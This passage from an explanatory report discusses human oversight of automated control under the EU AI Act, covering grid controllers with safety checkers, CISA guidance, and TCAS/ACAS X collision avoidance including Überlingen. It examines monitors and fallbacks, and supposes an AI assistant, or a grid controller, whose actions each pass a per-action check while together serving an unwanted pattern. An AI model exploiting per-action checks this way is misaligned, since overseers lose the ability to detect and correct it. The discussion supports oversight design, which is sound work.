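Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes with ordinary statistical variation but may act unpredictably in a cascading failure or a crisis unlike anything in its training data. The fixed limits around the AI may also be inadequate in such a crisis, because engineers write them for conditions they can imagine. Someone still has to notice when the grid has entered a state that the limits were not designed for.

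The number of corrections the checker makes would be one useful warning. In Malik's tests, the checker intervened about 24 times per run with the ordinary controller and 0.25 times with the more suitable one. If a grid controller that normally needs one correction a week suddenly needs ten in an hour, an operator should find out why, and can do so without understanding a neural network. But the checker cannot correct for a missing limit, so operators would also need to watch quantities that it does not use.

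The fallback also has to work. In the building trials, Trane's rules ran the equipment every second day, so everyone knew that the handover worked and that the rules were up to date. This was a by-product of the experiment, but a grid company could do the same by regularly handing control to its fallback controller or its operators. Cooling also tolerates more error than a power grid does. Luo and colleagues could accept small breaches of the limits on results and safely return to the old rules at any moment. A grid that an AI has been running close to its limits may not be in a safe state when the AI stops.

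### Is it oversight during use?

Article 14 requires oversight during use, so built-in limits alone would probably not satisfy it. Google's data centres go further, because operators set the limits, can stop the AI at any time, and have a fallback. The same arrangement for a grid controller would meet much of the article's requirement that people be able to override and stop a system, but it would leave open whether operators would know when to use these powers.

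*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for setting oversight in advance. It covers AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and its main example is an assistant that handles a research leader's correspondence. Before the agent starts, the person in charge specifies its goals, what it may not do, which values and commitments matter, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person reads the records and revises the instructions.

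A checker that reviews actions one at a time can also miss problems that appear only across many actions. In the example, the assistant has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it disproportionately declines students who have asked for supervision. A grid controller could do something similar by keeping every line just below its limit day after day, or by always wearing out the same circuit breaker. Each action would pass the check, and only a person who looked at a month of records with some idea of what the company wanted would see the problem.

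Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14, because reviewing the records helps people understand the system's limitations and the conditions for stopping help them intervene. They don't claim that such oversight can replace intervention during use. They also warn that documented limits and scheduled reviews can satisfy an inspector without changing what the system does. If people cannot properly specify, inspect and revise the conditions under which a system acts, they would postpone using it.

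A grid company would seem to have a good case that its oversight is effective if its engineers wrote the limits, watched the corrections, reviewed the results each month and could hand control to a tested fallback. If they only wrote the limits once and then left the controller alone, the limits would still be a safety device, but nobody would be overseeing the controller.

Sharma and Pursiainen, writing about infrastructure, reach a similar position, which they call "bounded autonomy". They require preset limits and a fallback even for tasks they would leave entirely to machines. They would allow greater autonomy only if people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They also cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that discusses using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment.

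### The security agencies' advice

Security agencies are more cautious. The voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* appeared on 3 December 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including power grids.

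It advises companies to limit AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop" because of safety concerns and delays. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

Applied strictly, the advice to keep a human in the loop would reverse Google's 2018 change and bring back the approvals its operators found too laborious. But the agencies say "limit", not "prohibit", and elsewhere they describe an arrangement closer to the design with a checker. Where AI actively updates the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other triggers that bring a person in. They also want companies to define when control returns to systems without AI, and to ensure that conventional automation or manual operation can take over.

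CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or what they can see and hear. For a battery or a reactor, a grid company could follow this advice without asking anyone to approve 288 decisions a day. An operator would approve changes to the limits and any action large enough to cross a threshold, and the checker would handle the rest.

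## Aircraft collision avoidance, where pilots must follow the machine

Operators in Google's data centres can overrule the cooling AI at any time. Airline pilots, by contrast, must normally obey when their collision avoidance system orders a climb or a descent, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

The system in general use is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which European rules call ACAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires it on aircraft with more than 19 seats or a mass above 5,700 kg. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the last of three layers of protection. Flight planning keeps routes apart, controllers keep aircraft apart, and TCAS acts in roughly the last minute if both have failed. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air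 about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970, although better radar and air traffic control account for part of this improvement.

### How TCAS chooses an order

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, once a second if they are a threat and every five seconds if not. Each reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the delay before it arrives shows the aircraft's distance. TCAS then projects the paths of its own aircraft and the other one forward at constant velocity. If the two would come too close, the pilots first hear a traffic alert, which helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they hear an order such as "climb" or "descend", called a "resolution advisory".

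TCAS calculates a standard climb and a standard descent and chooses the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap when the aircraft are closest. It then picks the gentlest order in that direction that still gives the minimum gap. Both calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will meet in 25 seconds. One receives an order to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. A pilot who reacts after five seconds, with the standard acceleration of a quarter of gravity, passes about 460 feet below the other aircraft. If the pilot spends another ten seconds checking whether the order makes sense, the gap shrinks to about 210 feet.

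When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so the two crews receive opposite orders. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced the risk of collision in earlier simulations about 8-fold if one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold if both had it and both crews responded.

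### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

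| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the order to climb; captain answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
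| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb; the descent continues | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller noticed the conflict too late. The controller was working alone because management had for years tolerated the second controller resting on quiet nights. The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from the left. Controllers may not know what TCAS has ordered, and ICAO warns in its procedures that they can unknowingly contradict it.

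The Tupolev's pilots had all received TCAS training, but the BFU found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog account of the accident, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

The Boeing crew obeyed their order, but it did not save them. If they had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had flown the same path, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. The two orders were safe only if both crews obeyed. Pilots therefore have good reason to obey even when they have doubts, because the other crew may be relying on them.

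### The rule and its exceptions

Training objectives from 1997, which ICAO (2002) cited in a letter to governments, already told pilots to follow a TCAS order over a conflicting instruction from a controller. In the month of the collision, Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, published *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which urged all crews to follow TCAS orders. But FlightGlobal reported that countries had been giving their pilots different advice. According to MiGFlug, ICAO amended its regulations in November 2003 to give TCAS orders precedence.

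The European rule, as reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an order from the collision avoidance system immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". A controller who hears that a crew is following such an order must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is returning to its previous instructions.

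Pilots can learn this procedure without studying the algorithm. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 19* explains that they must not manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. They must obey the controller until the collision avoidance system issues an order. When it does, IATA, the airlines' association, tells them to disconnect the autopilot, follow the order smoothly and promptly, inform the controller, and return to their assigned altitude once the conflict is over.

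An airline manual quoted on a pilots' forum, *From our Operations Manual Part A (EU-OPS)*, gives warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground precedence over TCAS. Seeing another aircraft is a weaker reason to deviate from a TCAS order, because the pilot may be looking at a different aircraft from the one that triggered it, and distances are hard to judge at night. Pilots can recognise the permitted exceptions from other instruments, without working out how TCAS chose the order.

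Article 14 of the AI Act requires that humans be able to override high-risk systems. A pilot flying by hand can override the collision avoidance system, but aviation law limits when they may do so.

### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to check how pilots respond to TCAS orders. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds. Under a strict method, they judged each response only by whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Under a second method, they allowed the pilot five seconds to react and accounted for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

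| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | With allowance for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No measurable response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The 34% figure is high mostly because of the method. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet a minute who is ordered to level off needs more than nine seconds to do so, even if he or she responds exactly as prescribed. The strict method judges the response after eight seconds, when the aircraft is still climbing, and therefore counts it as opposite to the order.

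But the second method also showed serious problems. Only 30% of pilots followed an order to climb and 34% an order to descend, and nearly a quarter made no measurable response to either. In the few close encounters that the researchers could compare, crews who followed a descend order passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for crews who did not respond.

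*TCAS RA Not Followed*, a joint survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, collected responses from 3,800 pilots. They had not followed 15% of orders, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft cannot be the whole explanation, because the radar study also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see the traffic in time.

Unnecessary orders may also make pilots less responsive, which would be under-reliance rather than automation bias. About 65% of the orders in the radar study were to level off. Crews typically receive these when they are climbing or descending quickly towards their assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond it. They already plan to level off, so the order may seem pointless.

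Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots in a simulator complied fully in 68% of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of each order's duration. A training programme helped. Automating the manoeuvre increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

Airbus nevertheless chose automation for its A380 and A350. According to 50 Sky Shades, these aircraft can climb or descend as ordered without pilot action, and Airbus added the function partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace. The automatic manoeuvre moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. There is no longer a five-second wait for a person to react, but someone still has to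 notice if the aircraft does not follow the order.

### ACAS X, a table of costs

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large collection of if-then rules. Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. In the early 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began supporting a successor, ACAS X. Its designers specified how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer calculated the best instruction to give pilots in each situation.

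For climb and descent orders, five values describe the situation: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous order, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible orders, plus "clear of conflict". The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also order turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the horizontal options as a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

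The model lets the other aircraft accelerate at random and the pilot respond after a random delay. A collision has a very high cost. Giving an order, strengthening it or reversing it each has a small one. A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of possible collision:

expected cost of an action = cost of the action + sum over possible next states of (probability of the state × lowest expected cost from there)

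In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an order carries a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 0.5% without an order and 0.1% with an order to climb, the expected penalty is 50 points for doing nothing and 20 for ordering the climb (10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the order itself), so ACAS X orders the climb. Ten seconds earlier, the risk from waiting might have been only 0.12%, because there was still time to give the order later. The expected penalty would then have been 12 points for waiting and 20 for the order, so ACAS X would not have given one.

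The computer stores the results for every combination of values in a table. In flight, ACAS X cannot determine the exact situation because its sensors are imperfect. It therefore averages each action's penalties over the likely situations, weighted by probability, and selects the action with the lowest average. Further penalties prevent unsuitable orders, such as a descent close to the ground.

A pilot could easily mistake some of the results for faults. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the table gives no order when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some distance away, because it will soon be clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below. It also gives none just before an unavoidable collision, because neither climbing nor descending would help. Engineers can explain such cases afterwards, but no pilot could trace the calculation during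 an encounter.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X significantly improved safety and alert rates compared with TCAS across several sets of encounters. It also ordered pilots to reverse direction less often, and fewer encounters involved aircraft crossing each other's altitude. Katz and colleagues add that years of monitoring TCAS helped the developers greatly reduce unwanted alerts. With fewer unwanted alerts, pilots have less reason to ignore the ones they receive.

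### How regulators came to accept it

RTCA, the American standards organisation for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Regulators, manufacturers, and pilots' and controllers' unions take part in developing RTCA's standards. They considered evidence of what the table does, which did not depend on anyone being able to read it.

Much of that evidence came from simulation. Researchers used nine months of radar tracks from most of the continental United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another, then generated many artificial encounters. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If these happened once in a billion encounters, an ordinary simulation would need billions of runs. Engineers can generate dangerous encounters, say, 1,000 times as often as they occur and count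 each as a thousandth of an encounter. Another program uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

Formal analysis covers all possible encounters under stated assumptions, while simulation covers only a sample. Researchers have also compressed the tables into neural networks and developed tools to check these networks, for example by testing whether a network always outputs an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are in level flight and the other is below. Both the proofs and the simulations that assume pilots respond apply only where their assumptions hold, and the European radar data give good reason to test what happens when pilots don't respond.

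Developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight-test campaigns, mainly to check the simulations and find problems. Airline pilots then used ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and aircraft tracking needed changes. Developers had already spent 15 months repeatedly testing and adjusting the system.

Regulators and researchers continue to monitor TCAS and ACAS X in service. Each time either system gives an order, it broadcasts the details, which they collect to look for faults in the system, procedures or training.

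Even a system that works as designed cannot prevent every collision. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended and that the accident shows the need for ACAS Xr, a collision avoidance system for helicopters.

### The AI Act and Europe's aviation levels

The AI Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Article 108 provides for the Act's requirements to enter aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out this work and refers to the part of the Act on requirements for high-risk systems, which includes Article 14.

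EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

In a separate, non-binding concept paper, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to advanced automation and reinforcement learning, and invited comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper, summarises the levels as follows.

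| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct interaction with the AI |
| 1A and 1B | Improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2A and 2B | Chooses and carries out actions, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Keeps full control and can override at any moment |
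| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Watches from a distance and can step in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None |

TCAS does not fit these levels well, and it probably falls outside the definition of AI because it follows fixed rules. When a pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, the arrangement resembles Level 1B, except that the pilot has almost no choice. The automatic version is closer to Level 2. The levels describe who can act, but in collision avoidance it matters just as much who is required to obey.

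At Level 3, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the work of a human overseer. According to the blog post, this is meant to satisfy Article 14. That is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement of a human overseer, though EASA may have more freedom because it is writing separate aviation rules.

EASA also distinguishes the explanations users need from those engineers and accident investigators need. ACAS X already works roughly this way, since the pilot gets a short order and engineers can study the model, cost function and test results for months.

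### Why a power grid is harder

ACAS X has a very narrow task. Its vertical logic chooses among 17 outputs based on five values. A grid controller has far more possible actions, and the effect of each depends on power flows across the grid. Nobody could precompute a table covering every state of a national grid.

Encounters between aircraft are also short. In the European data, orders lasted 13 to 29 seconds on average, depending on their type, and the crew could then return to its assigned altitude. A switching action can affect the grid for hours, so a grid controller needs to plan much further ahead.

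Aviation also has far more data than grid control. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, and EUROCONTROL's data contained over a million encounters. Two aircraft approaching each other over Germany behave much like two over Ohio, so evidence from one place is useful in another. But each power grid has its own lines, power stations and weak points, and large blackouts are too rare to provide many examples.

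Grid operators also have less reason than pilots to obey strictly, because rejecting a switching plan does not usually make a matching order in another control room dangerous. Automatic switching of a single shunt reactor would be closer to collision avoidance, since the reactor has two positions and responds mainly to one voltage. But the reactor's effect depends on the strength of the surrounding grid, so engineers would have to repeat much of the testing at each substation.
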